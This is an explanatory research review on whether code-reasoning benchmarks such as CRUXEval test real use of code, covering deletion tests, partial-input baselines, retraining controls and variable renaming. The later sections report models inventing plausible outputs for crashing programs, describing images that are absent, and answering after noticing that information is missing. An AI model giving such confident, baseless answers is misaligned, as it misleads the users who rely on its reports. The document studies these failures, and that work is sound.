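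The V stands for a family of models, such as all the models that someone could get by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model. The measure depends on the family because information can be present without being usable. Encrypting a film review doesn't destroy the information about whether the critic liked the film, but it makes that information useless to a model that can't decrypt it. The formula is

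*I*(X → Y) = *H*(Y) − *H*(Y | X)

Here X is the input and Y is the right answer. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, so a probability of one half is one bit of surprise and a quarter is two. *H*(Y) is the average surprise for the best model in the family when it is given an empty input. *H*(Y | X) is the same quantity when the model is given the real input.

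In practice, a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model with the inputs and another without them. For a single question, the difference in surprise is

−log₂(probability without the input) + log₂(probability with the input).

The measure needs a slight change for code benchmarks, because each question contains both a program and its input. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a conditional form, due to Hewitt and colleagues, that could separate the two. Both copies of the model would receive the input, but only one would receive the program. If the correct output has a probability of 10% without the program and 80% with it, the program adds 3 bits of information. But if the program is quicksort and the input is [3, 1, 2], a model might give the sorted list a probability of 40% without seeing any code. The program would then add only 1 bit, assuming the probability with it is still 80%. If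 40% were enough to make the sorted list the most likely answer, greedy decoding would produce it with or without the program, and an exact-match test would record no difference.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the measure to expose shortcuts in SNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Answering properly requires both sentences. BERT got 1.06 to 1.31 bits from the full input, depending on the type of answer, and 0.55 to 0.59 bits from the second sentence alone, so about half of the usable information was available without the first sentence. Shuffling all the words removed less than 8% of the information. *Data Checklist* (2024) turns comparisons of this kind into routine tests for datasets, mostly using fine-tuned copies of the model T5.

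The measure would be harder to apply to CRUXEval than to SNLI. SNLI has three possible answers, while an output prediction answer can be any Python value. Ethayarajh and colleagues left open-ended text for future work because a model that generates text doesn't directly provide a probability for every possible answer. Input prediction would be harder still, since many different inputs can be right and a tester would have to add up all their probabilities.

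Fine-tuning is another obstacle. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, replaced it with a few examples in the prompt and found that the estimates stayed consistent when they changed the examples. But the definition calls for the best model in the family, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that with large language models, researchers can only assume that training has found it.

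Fine-tuning shows how much a model could learn to get out of the code, whereas a deletion test examines the model as people use it. That model may ignore code it could have used.

### Reasoning models and other benchmarks

A limited literature search in December 2026 found no repeat of the deletion test on reasoning models or on any benchmark other than CRUXEval. Štorek and colleagues extended their experiments on long prompts to JavaScript and PHP but report deletion results only for Python. They write that models rely heavily on shortcuts to solve "existing code understanding benchmarks", but the deletion evidence for that claim comes only from CRUXEval.

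The result may not carry over to reasoning models. A model that works through a function line by line may have a better chance of noticing that a variable doesn't exist than one that must answer at once. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found that even on complete programs, models did much better with reasoning on than off.

The closest later study on CRUXEval is by Spiess and colleagues, who tested reasoning models on changed inputs and rewritten code but deleted no lines. They also tested whether models predict errors, which is relevant to any repeat of the incomplete-program experiment because many incomplete programs crash. They collected inputs that make intact CRUXEval functions raise an error and asked three models for the output with the benchmark's usual prompt. GPT-5 Nano predicted an error 73% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and GPT-5.2 15%,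 although all three score at least 96% on the original questions. Spiess and colleagues suggest that models may invent a plausible value because the prompt seems to ask for one. If so, even a strong reasoning model might keep supplying values for programs that crash.

Repeating the experiment wouldn't require all 71,994 versions. No CRUXEval function has more than 12 deletable lines, so testing every single-line deletion would take fewer than 9,600 questions per task. About a quarter of these deletions don't change the answer, and running the programs in Python first would filter them out. The remaining questions would be few enough to run on a reasoning model, and they would test whether it detects one missing line, which the published averages barely measure.

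## Why a model can be right when lines are missing

Štorek and colleagues argue that if a model still answers correctly after critical lines are removed from a program, "it cannot be reasoning about the specific provided code" and must be relying on memorised patterns.

A model that gives the original answer when lines are missing may still be using the provided code. It could read the remaining lines, work out what is missing and trace the repaired function to the right answer. There are at least five ways to get the original answer from an incomplete program, and only some of them are shortcuts. Follow-up tests can distinguish between them, which isn't possible from accuracy alone.

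### Five ways to reach the original answer

Gu and colleagues print this function, shown here with shorter variable names, as one that GPT-4 solved without writing out its steps:

```python
def f(s):
    s = s.lower()
    count = 0
    for c in s:
        if c.isalpha():
            count += 1
    return count
```

It counts the letters in a string, so "The computer factory" gives 18.

Sometimes the missing line doesn't affect the output. The function still returns 18 without `s = s.lower()`, because capital letters also count as letters. The interpreter baseline already accounts for these cases.

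A model may also be able to guess the answer from the input alone. Another of Gu and colleagues' examples removes a prefix from a string if the string starts with it. Given "Vipra" and "via", it returns "Vipra" unchanged, because the capital V doesn't match. Plenty of string functions leave some inputs alone, so repeating the input is a reasonable guess for a model that can't see the code. (GPT-4 could see the code and still got this one wrong.)

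Guessing can work for input prediction too. One function strips a speaker's name from the start of a line of text, so an answer that copies the target output into the text argument passes with almost any name. GPT-4 copied the target output but gave an empty string as the name, which makes the function loop forever.

Štorek and colleagues' incomplete versions of each of the 800 functions include one with nothing left below the signature, which is close to a test of guessing without code. The signature still includes argument names, and a name like `prefix` is a clue, so a stricter test would replace them with neutral ones.

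Models differ in how often they guess correctly, so the guessing rate has to be measured for each one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options from legal multiple-choice questions without the questions. On a set of 400, GPT-5.6 picked the right option 52% of the time and DeepSeek R1 23%, which is no better than chance. Both models reason before answering, so reasoning doesn't explain the difference. Another model's rate was 34% without a prompt to reason first and 39% with one, a difference that could be noise.

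Memorization of a benchmark item is easiest to detect when the missing line contains an arbitrary detail. The function that replaces five 7s with "seg" returns "774seg22" for the input "7747777722". If the `replace` line is removed, a reader can still see that the loop looks for five 7s and might guess that it deletes them, which would give "77422". But "seg" appears nowhere in the remaining code, so a model that still answers "774seg22" has almost certainly seen the item before.

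A model that has memorised only the published answer will fail on a new input such as "4777775", while one that has memorised the function can still answer "4seg5". Testing with functions that no model has seen rules out both kinds of memory, and Gu and colleagues point out that their method of generating and filtering functions can produce new ones.

It is hard to tell whether a model has recognised a common algorithm or repaired the code. If a model still sorts [3, 1, 2] correctly when a quicksort program is missing the lines that split the list, it may have recognised quicksort and sorted the list directly, or it may have restored the missing lines and traced the repaired code.

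These possibilities lead to different answers if the last line is changed to put the larger elements first. The repaired function then sorts in descending order, so a model that repairs it and follows the remaining code will output [3, 2, 1]. A model that answers from recognition will still output [1, 2, 3].

Finally, the model may infer the missing line from the rest of the function. Without `count = 0`, the letter counter stops with an error the first time it tries to add 1, and almost any programmer would see what is missing. A model that restores the line and traces the function to get 18 has to use the remaining code, so its answer isn't the failure the test is meant to detect.

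Developers train some models to fill in missing code. In a technique called fill-in-the-middle, they split training text at random points and reorder the pieces, so that the model learns to write a missing middle from the text on both sides (*From Output to Evaluation*, 2025). *Assertion Messages with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Code* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Codestral-22B among the models trained this way. Štorek and colleagues tested Codestral and an instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model.

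Their method also produces many gaps that are easy to fill. If a function has *n* deletable lines and its only `return` is the last one, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ of its 2ⁿ − 1 incomplete versions lack that line, which is slightly more than half. These versions return `None` if they run without an error. But if a function builds up `count` over five lines and then ends, it's easy to see that it was meant to return `count`.

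A tester can check whether a model inferred the missing code by asking the model to write it. *BenchMarker* (2026) does something similar with multiple-choice tests. A model answers from the options alone and then guesses the missing question, and a second prompt is used to judge how well the guess matches the original. Checking the guess is easier with code, because a tester can run the completed function and see whether it returns the model's answer.

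A model that remembered the answer could write code to fit it, so a match isn't proof. A stricter test also changes one of the remaining lines. If `isalpha` becomes `isdigit`, which checks for digits, a model that repairs and traces the code should change its answer from 18 to 0.

Research on multiple-choice tests suggests that models use a mix of these methods. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that Meta's open model LLaMA could sometimes reconstruct a missing question from the answer options, but not often enough to explain all its correct answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models and found that they also recalled facts, eliminated options and looked for patterns among the choices. Both papers caution against assuming that every correct answer to a partial question comes from a superficial shortcut.

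### What the prompts ask for

The output prediction prompt encourages models to repair incomplete code. The answer must be a literal, meaning a plain value such as 18 or "abc", with no function calls, unfinished expressions or extra information. If the code would crash, no literal is correct. A model shown the letter counter without `count = 0` still has to give one, and 18 is both the most sensible guess and the only answer the benchmark scores as correct.

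The clause "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete" could mean that the model should run the code exactly as written, or that it should give a value no matter what is wrong with the code. The two readings lead to different answers for a program that crashes.

The phrase comes from CRUXEval's prompts, which Gu and colleagues wrote for intact functions. In their prompt for GPT models, it follows an instruction not to output any extra information, so read literally, it means the model should not comment on problems. *Playing Psychic* (2026) still uses the same wording. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a study of how well models understand their own incorrect code, has a much clearer prompt that asks for the output "when executing the Python code as provided".

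The input prediction prompt has no such phrase. If the letter counter has lost its `return` line, no input will make it return 18, but the prompt doesn't allow that as an answer. The only useful reading is that the function is supposed to be complete, so repairing the code doesn't go against the instructions. This might help explain why accuracy fell less on input prediction than on output prediction, although lenient marking could have the same effect.

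A tester could measure how much the wording matters by using two prompts for the same incomplete function:

- One asks what Python would do with the code exactly as written, and accepts "error" as an answer.
- The other explains that lines are missing and asks what the complete function would return.

A model that understands the code should change its answer when the question changes. If it gives the original output for both versions of the question, even when the missing line was impossible to guess, there is much stronger evidence that it is using a shortcut.

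### Marking each answer twice

Each answer should also get two marks, one for matching the original output and one for matching what the incomplete version really does. The letter counter shows why. Imagine three models that all solve the intact function:

- A tracer does exactly what Python would do, and reports errors.
- A repairer fills in obvious gaps and then traces the result.
- A reciter has memorised the published answer and never looks at the code.

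This is how they would respond if each of the six lines went missing in turn:

| Deleted line | Python's result | Tracer | Repairer | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s = s.lower()` | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| `count = 0` | Error | Error | 18 | 18 |
| `for c in s:` | Error | Error | 18 | 18 |
| `if c.isalpha():` | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| `count += 1` | Error | Error | 18 | 18 |
| `return count` | `None` | `None` | 18 | 18 |
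| **Matches the original output** | | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| **Matches Python's result** | | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Štorek and colleagues mark answers only against the original output. The repairer has never seen the benchmark and follows the code every time, yet this marking makes it look almost the same as the reciter. On these six versions, their formula gives the repairer a sensitivity of 0.17 and the reciter 0, so anyone using the formula would conclude that both barely need the code.

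The second mark clearly identifies the tracer, but the repairer and the reciter still score similarly. They differ only when the `if` line is missing. The function then runs normally and counts every character, including the two spaces. The indentation looks slightly odd, but Python accepts it and nothing obviously needs fixing, so the repairer answers 20. Versions that run and return a different value are the most useful for a deletion test, and a tester should report them separately.

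Some answers will match neither result. "77422" is wrong for the function that replaces 7s, but a sensible attempt to repair that function could produce it. Marking such an answer as a plain failure hides that the model used the code.

For input prediction, the tester can run the model's proposed input through both the original function and the incomplete version.

*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* already uses this kind of double marking for programs with small changes. The paper uses the term "reversion" for cases where a model gives the output of the original program instead of the changed one. On changed versions of common list functions, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a 2023 model, was right 37% of the time and reverted 54% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, was right 99.9% of the time and never reverted. Familiarity made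 a large difference for DeepSeek-Coder, which reverted only 8% of the time on changed versions of randomly generated functions.

When that study measured reversion, it left out True-or-False questions, because any wrong answer would automatically match the other program's output. It also kept only changed programs that ran without errors and gave a different output, so every question had a correct answer. Both choices are worth copying in a deletion test, and the second would exclude deletions that crash the program or don't change its output.

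### Completion semantics

Double marking still assumes that an incomplete program has at most two reasonable answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, take a more general view. They treat an incomplete program as standing for a whole set of possible complete programs. They call this completion semantics, and illustrate it with a function like this one, in the language C:

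```c
int f(struct S *r) {
    int *p = r->a;
    memset(r, 0, sizeof(*r));
    return p[0];
}
```

The function takes a record `r`, saves the location its field `a` points to, fills the record with zeros, and returns the first number at the saved location. Does it always return zero?

The return value depends on the definition of `struct S`, which is missing. If `a` is a list of numbers stored inside the struct, `memset` wipes those numbers and the function returns zero. If `a` is only a pointer to numbers stored elsewhere, `memset` wipes the pointer and leaves the numbers alone, so the function could return anything. Both definitions are normal C, and the code shown doesn't reveal which one the programmer used.

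In Liu and colleagues' terms, a completion is any text that keeps the fragment and adds to it. A completion model, written *M*, is the set of completions that we agree to allow. A claim *Q* about the fragment can then be true in two ways:

- *Q* holds existentially if at least one completion in *M* makes it true.
- *Q* holds universally if every completion in *M* makes it true.

A bug report is usually an existential claim that something could go wrong, while a claim that code is safe is universal. If *M* allows both definitions of `struct S`, "f returns zero" holds existentially but not universally.

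The choice of *M* can decide whether a bug report is right. One report to cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, concerned a function that writes a character into a block of memory without checking for space. Liu and colleagues' system wrote a program that caused an overflow by setting aside one byte and calling the function twice. The developers had rejected the report because the code that calls the function is responsible for checking the space first. The overflow happens in the system's program, but cURL never uses the function that way.

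Their system, WitGen, tests a reported bug by trying to build a witness, meaning a complete program in which the bug really happens. GPT-5.4 receives the function and the claim, writes the missing surroundings, and gets up to three attempts. A separate check, such as a memory error detector, decides whether the bug occurred. The researchers tried this on real bugs and on false reports:

| Reports | Number | Witness found | Unrealistic witness | No witness |
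|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known security flaws | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| False AI-generated reports to cURL | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Real errors in small test programs | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| False errors in small test programs | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The system found unrealistic witnesses for 11 of the 27 false reports. When the researchers allowed any program that compiled and triggered the bug, that number rose to 19. When they added the missing context to the prompt, such as "single-threaded" or a limit on the size of the numbers, it fell to zero. They wrote this context by hand to match the reasons the reports were false, which makes the drop to zero less impressive. The result still supports their main point that an answer about incomplete code can change when the assumptions change.

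The same idea helps to interpret a deletion test. Liu and colleagues' default definition adds code only before and after a fragment, but they permit other definitions, and this test needs one that allows new lines in the middle. Marking answers against the original output then allows only one completion, the published function. Marking them against Python's result allows only the code as it stands.

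A repairer works with the plausible completions in between. For the letter counter without `count = 0`, someone could start the count at 1 and get 19, but hardly anyone would. Nearly every plausible completion returns 18, so 18 is close to universally true. For the function that replaces 7s, the missing line could delete them, replace them with a single 7 or insert any other text, so "774seg22" is only one of many possibilities.

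This suggests a second baseline alongside the interpreter's. A tester could have a model fill in each incomplete version many times, run the completions, and record how often they give the original output. If 95 out of 100 completions return 18, an answer of 18 is no evidence of a shortcut. But a model that answers "774seg22" when only one completion in 100 returns it probably remembers the answer. The functions would have to be new, because a model that had memorised CRUXEval might reproduce the missing lines from memory and make them look easy to guess.

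### When the missing line can't be guessed

Štorek and colleagues could reply that repair also depends on patterns from training, and that a model restores `count = 0` because it has seen thousands of counters that start at zero. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues list variable names and earlier exposure to similar code among the things that shape which completions a model considers. So there is no sharp line between inferring code and remembering it, but a useful test is whether the model's answer changes when the remaining lines change.

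Inference also becomes a less convincing explanation as more of the code is removed. If the letter counter loses its `if`, `count += 1` and `return` lines, only a lower-case string, a counter set to zero and an empty loop remain. The function might have counted letters, vowels, spaces or anything else, so a model that still answers 18 is guessing or remembering. Štorek and colleagues found that models still gave the original output in roughly one case in six with half of the lines removed, and it seems unlikely that they inferred the missing code in all of those cases.

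The larger concern is code outside benchmarks, where the line that matters is often one no reader could guess. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) asked models to complete single lines in real code that was prone to bugs. GPT-4o wrote a correct line 32% of the time and a buggy one 34% of the time, and most of its buggy lines exactly matched the original project's mistake. Across the models tested, correct and buggy completions were about equally common. These lines are probably harder than average, since developers had already got them wrong, but they're also the lines where a mistake matters.

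Correctly filling in a missing line can be the wrong response, because the missing line may be the bug. For example, a programmer may have forgotten to check that a block of memory has enough space. A model that silently adds the check will report that the code is safe.

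## Why a falling score does not prove that the code was used

Even a sharp drop in accuracy after lines are deleted does not show that the model needed the code or that the benchmark is sound. The damaged program itself may have caused errors, or the model may have output a refusal instead of an answer. The deletion may also have removed a clue that a shortcut relied on.

These causes make accuracy fall faster, so they don't undermine the main finding of Štorek and colleagues, that accuracy on CRUXEval falls too slowly. But they cast doubt on conclusions drawn from a steep fall, such as the suggestion that larger models rely more on the code because their accuracy drops faster.

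### Damaged code is unlike the training data

Most of the code that language models learn from was written to run. Functions with an empty loop or an undefined variable are rare in it, so a model may do badly on them just because they are unfamiliar. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the test questions differ systematically from the training examples.

Research on image classifiers shows how large the effect can be. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, studied methods that rank the pixels of an image by how much they matter to a classifier. A common way to check a ranking was to blank out the top pixels and see how far accuracy fell. The researchers suspected that the blanks themselves caused much of the fall, so they devised a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

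1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under study.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Test it on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times to reduce the effect of chance.

The new classifier was trained on blanked images, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Any remaining fall in its score should come mostly from the lost information.

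On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard classifier got 76.68% of intact images right. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were blanked. A classifier trained on images with the same damage scored 63.53%. Without this second classifier, a tester would have concluded that the missing pixels held nearly all the useful information, even though the remaining 10% were enough for most of the score.

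Hooker and colleagues also ran a small artificial experiment that is closer to a deletion test, because they knew which inputs mattered. Each example had 16 numbers, and only four carried information about the answer. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the other 12 were deleted, even though they were uninformative. With retraining, it held steady until the deletions reached the four informative numbers. All 16 numbers contained noise from a shared source, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it out, and deleting them disrupted that cancellation.

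Retraining is rarely practical with large language models. Štorek and colleagues used 47 GPU-days across all their experiments just to run the open models, and ROAR would require training new models for each share of deleted lines. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model such as GPT-4.1 from scratch.

Fine-tuning an existing model on incomplete programs would take less compute, but the tester would have to choose which answers to teach. Training on the original programs' outputs teaches the model to repair or guess, while training on what Python returns for the incomplete programs teaches it to trace the remaining code. Either way, the fine-tuned model is different from the one under test.

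Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR also evaluates a different model from the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of duplicated information is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later identified a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores, so retraining isn't a perfect control even where it is feasible.

Štorek and colleagues argue against unfamiliar inputs as an explanation for a different result, about where code sits in a long prompt. They don't discuss this explanation for the deletion test.

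### Controls that don't need retraining

A tester who can't retrain a model can still estimate how much its score falls because incomplete code looks strange. The tester can do this by deleting lines that don't affect the answer. For example, the letter counter from the previous section still returns 18 for "The computer factory" without `s = s.lower()`. If a model answers correctly when given the full code but stops answering 18 when that line is deleted, lost information can't be the reason.

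Hooker and colleagues used a similar control when they compared each ranking of pixels with a random one. Many popular methods were no better than a random ranking.

Here is how the control might work for two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on intact code | 80% | 80% |
| Score with one harmless line deleted | 76% | 45% |
| Score with one important line deleted | 30% | 30% |
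| Fall beyond the harmless deletion | 46 points | 15 points |

Removing an important line lowers both models' scores by 50 points. For model B, removing an irrelevant line causes most of the same drop, so the missing content explains little of it.

Comparing important deletions with harmless ones is fair only if the deletions are otherwise alike. They should remove the same number of lines, of similar length, and the important deletions should leave code that runs, because harmless ones always do. About a quarter of single-line deletions in CRUXEval are harmless, so a tester would have plenty to choose from. Deleting a harmless line also leaves less code to trace. This is hard to avoid, and it may raise accuracy and hide part of the drop caused by the code's strangeness.

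Researchers can also replace a line with a visible marker instead of deleting it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured how much markers help models find gaps. Models saw a document next to a copy with about 10% of its contents removed and had to identify what was missing, a task that a simple program could do perfectly.

On code changes from GitHub, the best model reached an F1 score of only 40%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, two of the ten models in the CRUXEval deletion test, scored 36% and 29%. When the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 65%.

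Those models are now old, and gaps should be easier to spot in CRUXEval's short functions, but a tester still can't assume that a model has noticed a plain deletion. In the poems and number sequences that Fu and colleagues also used, models did worse when less was missing, which is a concern for tests that delete one line. The researchers suggest that models miss gaps because attention, the mechanism that connects pieces of text to each other, has nothing to connect to where text is absent.

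A marker is unusual text, which may itself lower the score. Replacing harmless lines with the marker as well would show how large this effect is.

The easiest control to add is a sentence telling the model that code is missing, but this changes the model's behavior as well as the information it has. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six visual question-answering benchmarks. Four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its score dropped markedly, even though the questions contained the same clues.

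A tester who adds a warning only to prompts with incomplete programs could mistake the effect of the warning for the effect of the missing code. Prompts with intact programs should include the same warning, in wording that is true of both, such as "some lines may be missing".

### Shortcuts that need the deleted line

Harmless deletions don't help with shortcuts that depend on an important line. This function is bubble sort, another textbook sorting algorithm, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring elements that are in the wrong order:

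```python
def f(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(len(a) - 1):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
    return a
```

A model that never traces code could still give the sorted list whenever the prompt contains the line that swaps two elements. The function has 31 incomplete versions, and 16 of them lack that line. If the model changes its answer on those 16, its semantic recall sensitivity is 16/31, or 0.52. A model that also needs the comparison to recognise sorting would keep its answer on only seven versions and score 24/31, or 0.77.

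Neither model has followed the loop. The more clues a shortcut needs, the more its results look like those of careful reading. In quicksort, a clue could be a variable name such as `pivot`. In a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, it could be a familiar opening like `fib = [0, 1]`.

Natural language researchers ran into this problem years ago with partial-input baselines, in which they train and test a model on only part of each question. The model gets the same kind of partial question both times, so distribution shift is much less of a concern.

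The best-known results come from SNLI, a benchmark of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone. It answered 67.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar benchmark with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

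The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the second sentence left clues in it. They saw the first sentence and often contradicted it by adding a word like "nobody" or by saying that someone was asleep. Models that saw both sentences also did much better on the questions that the one-sentence classifier got right. The best of three scored 93.4% on those questions in SNLI and 72.7% on the rest.

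Other benchmarks had the same problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested ten natural language inference datasets and found that, on six of them, a model shown only the second sentence of each pair did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer.

Partial-input baselines still expose weak benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every frontier model in their comparison and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

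These successes show that a benchmark is open to shortcuts, but a failure doesn't show that it is free of them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting a code word in each sentence of SNLI's questions. The two words together gave away the answer:

| Word in the first sentence | B in the second | D in the second | F in the second |
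|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Either code word alone is compatible with all three answers, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use its code word to narrow them down. A model that sees both sentences can look up every answer in the table without understanding anything. A similar shortcut is possible with bubble sort if a model needs both the comparison and the swap to recognise it. The shortcut then fails when either line is deleted but still works on the intact function.

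Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A model given only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions the model had missed. In one of those questions, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model now chose "contradicts", apparently because people in front of a camera tend to smile in the training examples.

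Success with partial input also doesn't prove that a model ignores the rest when given the full input. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took questions that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model could answer and edited the context, such as the first sentence in SNLI, so that the right answer changed. A model trained on full questions gave the new answer on about three quarters of the 600 edited examples, so it usually used the context.

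The result has exceptions. Accuracy was only 42% when an edit changed the answer from "neither" to "follows". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) also found that models trained on full questions may still rely on partial-input clues, depending on the task and the data. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". The description also fits deletion tests, because a model that can answer correctly without a line may still use that line when it is there.

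### Models with little room to fall

Relative drops are meant to correct for weak models having fewer points to lose, but they don't work well when a model can guess some answers.

Suppose two models can each guess 15% of the answers without the code. One scores 77% on intact code and the other 20%, and both fall to 15% when lines are removed. Each has lost everything it gained from the code. But the relative drop is 81% for the strong model and only 25% for the weak one, which makes the weak model look as if it barely used the code.

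This could account for some of the steeper decline that Štorek and colleagues saw in larger models. A tester can correct for guessing by subtracting the guessing rate from the intact score before dividing:

(intact score − incomplete score) / (intact score − guessing rate)

Both models then show a drop of 100%. The correction becomes unreliable as the intact score approaches the guessing rate, because the result then depends on a few questions.

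A very low starting score can also exaggerate a relative drop. On SemTrace, a task that Štorek and colleagues designed to resist guessing, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite solved 33 of the 800 intact questions (4.12%), so losing those 33 would be a relative drop of 100%. In a PHP version of the task, some models scored zero from the start, which left the relative drop undefined. The researchers plotted these cases at −100% and explained this in the caption, but a reader who missed the explanation could think the models had lost an ability they never showed.

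### How often models decline to answer

A model may also notice that a program is incomplete and refuse to give an output. Exact-match scoring marks the refusal wrong, although refusing can be the most accurate response when, as Liu and colleagues argue, the remaining code is compatible with several programs.

A model can also refuse without tracing the code. Tools called linters can detect an undefined variable without running the program, and a model could do the same by checking whether each name is defined. It might then score near zero on incomplete programs while still using shortcuts on every intact one.

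The prompt that Štorek and colleagues used left almost no room for refusals, so they probably explain little of the fall on CRUXEval. They would matter more in a repeat with reasoning models and a freer prompt. Most measurements of how often models refuse come from other tasks:

| Study | What was missing or impossible | How often models declined or flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 2025 | One number in a school maths problem | o1 56%, GPT-4o 47%, DeepSeek R1 17% |
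| Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026 | Information needed to answer a question | 19% to 41% |
| *Refusing the Impossible*, 2026 | A way to satisfy a programming request | 31% on average for 17 open models |

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, also gave models the complete versions of their maths problems, and hardly any model declined to answer those. On harder competition problems with a missing condition, o1 declined 31% of the time and DeepSeek R1 only 4%. Reasoning models often identified the missing information early but continued, and wrote two to four times as much as on complete problems.

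Training models to reason can make them less likely to decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced appropriate refusals by 24% on average.

A model can identify that information is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had another model read the written reasoning to measure how often models identified a gap and how often they declined to answer. One Qwen3 model, after training on questions with missing information, identified the problem 77.8% of the time but declined only 63.6% of the time, so in at least 14% of cases it identified the gap and answered anyway. When the researchers trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before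 trying to solve it, the models declined nearly every time they identified a gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution without declining to answer.

The results for programming are similar. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), models responded to 54% of impossible requests, such as those involving software packages that don't exist, by writing code with no real basis. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be met. Rewording the requests changed the rate of baseless code by 21 percentage points.

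Models don't reliably decline to answer when the prompt allows it. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes coding models that were told to write "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% confident, but still tended to write a program. One model, asked to check whether a number was the difference of two squares, wrote code that checked whether it was the sum of two squares.

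The rate at which models respond as if a missing image were present can vary widely. Asadi and colleagues found that frontier models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time, rising to 90% to 100% for most models when the prompt included instructions typical of benchmark tests. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, given medical questions without the image, declined to answer in about 82% of almost 11,700 responses and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

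None of these studies asked models for the output of a program with lines deleted, and their refusal rates vary too much to apply any one of them to that task. A tester would have to count refusals in the deletion test itself, separately from wrong answers. The test should also include intact programs of similar difficulty, just as *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes both answerable and unanswerable questions. Otherwise, a model that refuses hard questions could appear good at spotting missing code.

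## Changing the code instead of removing it

A tester can also change a program while keeping it complete, then run the new version in Python and use its output as the correct answer. This avoids a problem with deleting code, which often makes the program crash and leaves no output to predict.

Here are some changes to the function that counts the letters in "The computer factory". The original answer is 18.

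| Change | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Rename `count` to `var1` | 18 |
| Add the false comment `# counts the words` | 18 |
| Start the count at 5 instead of 0 | 23 |
| Replace `isalpha` with `isspace`, which checks for spaces | 2 |

Renaming a variable or adding a comment keeps the function's behaviour, so a model that follows the code should keep its answer. Changing the starting count or the check alters the behaviour, so a model that still answers 18 is probably answering for the original program.

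### Renaming variables and functions

Changing the names in a Python program does not change what it computes. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) used this in *When Names Disappear* to test whether models predict outputs from a program's logic alone. They first replaced the names in two benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a set of Python classes (programs that bundle related data and functions), and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench.

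They then compared four kinds of new names:

- placeholders, such as `var1` and `method1`
- look-alikes, which are hard to tell apart by eye
- terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

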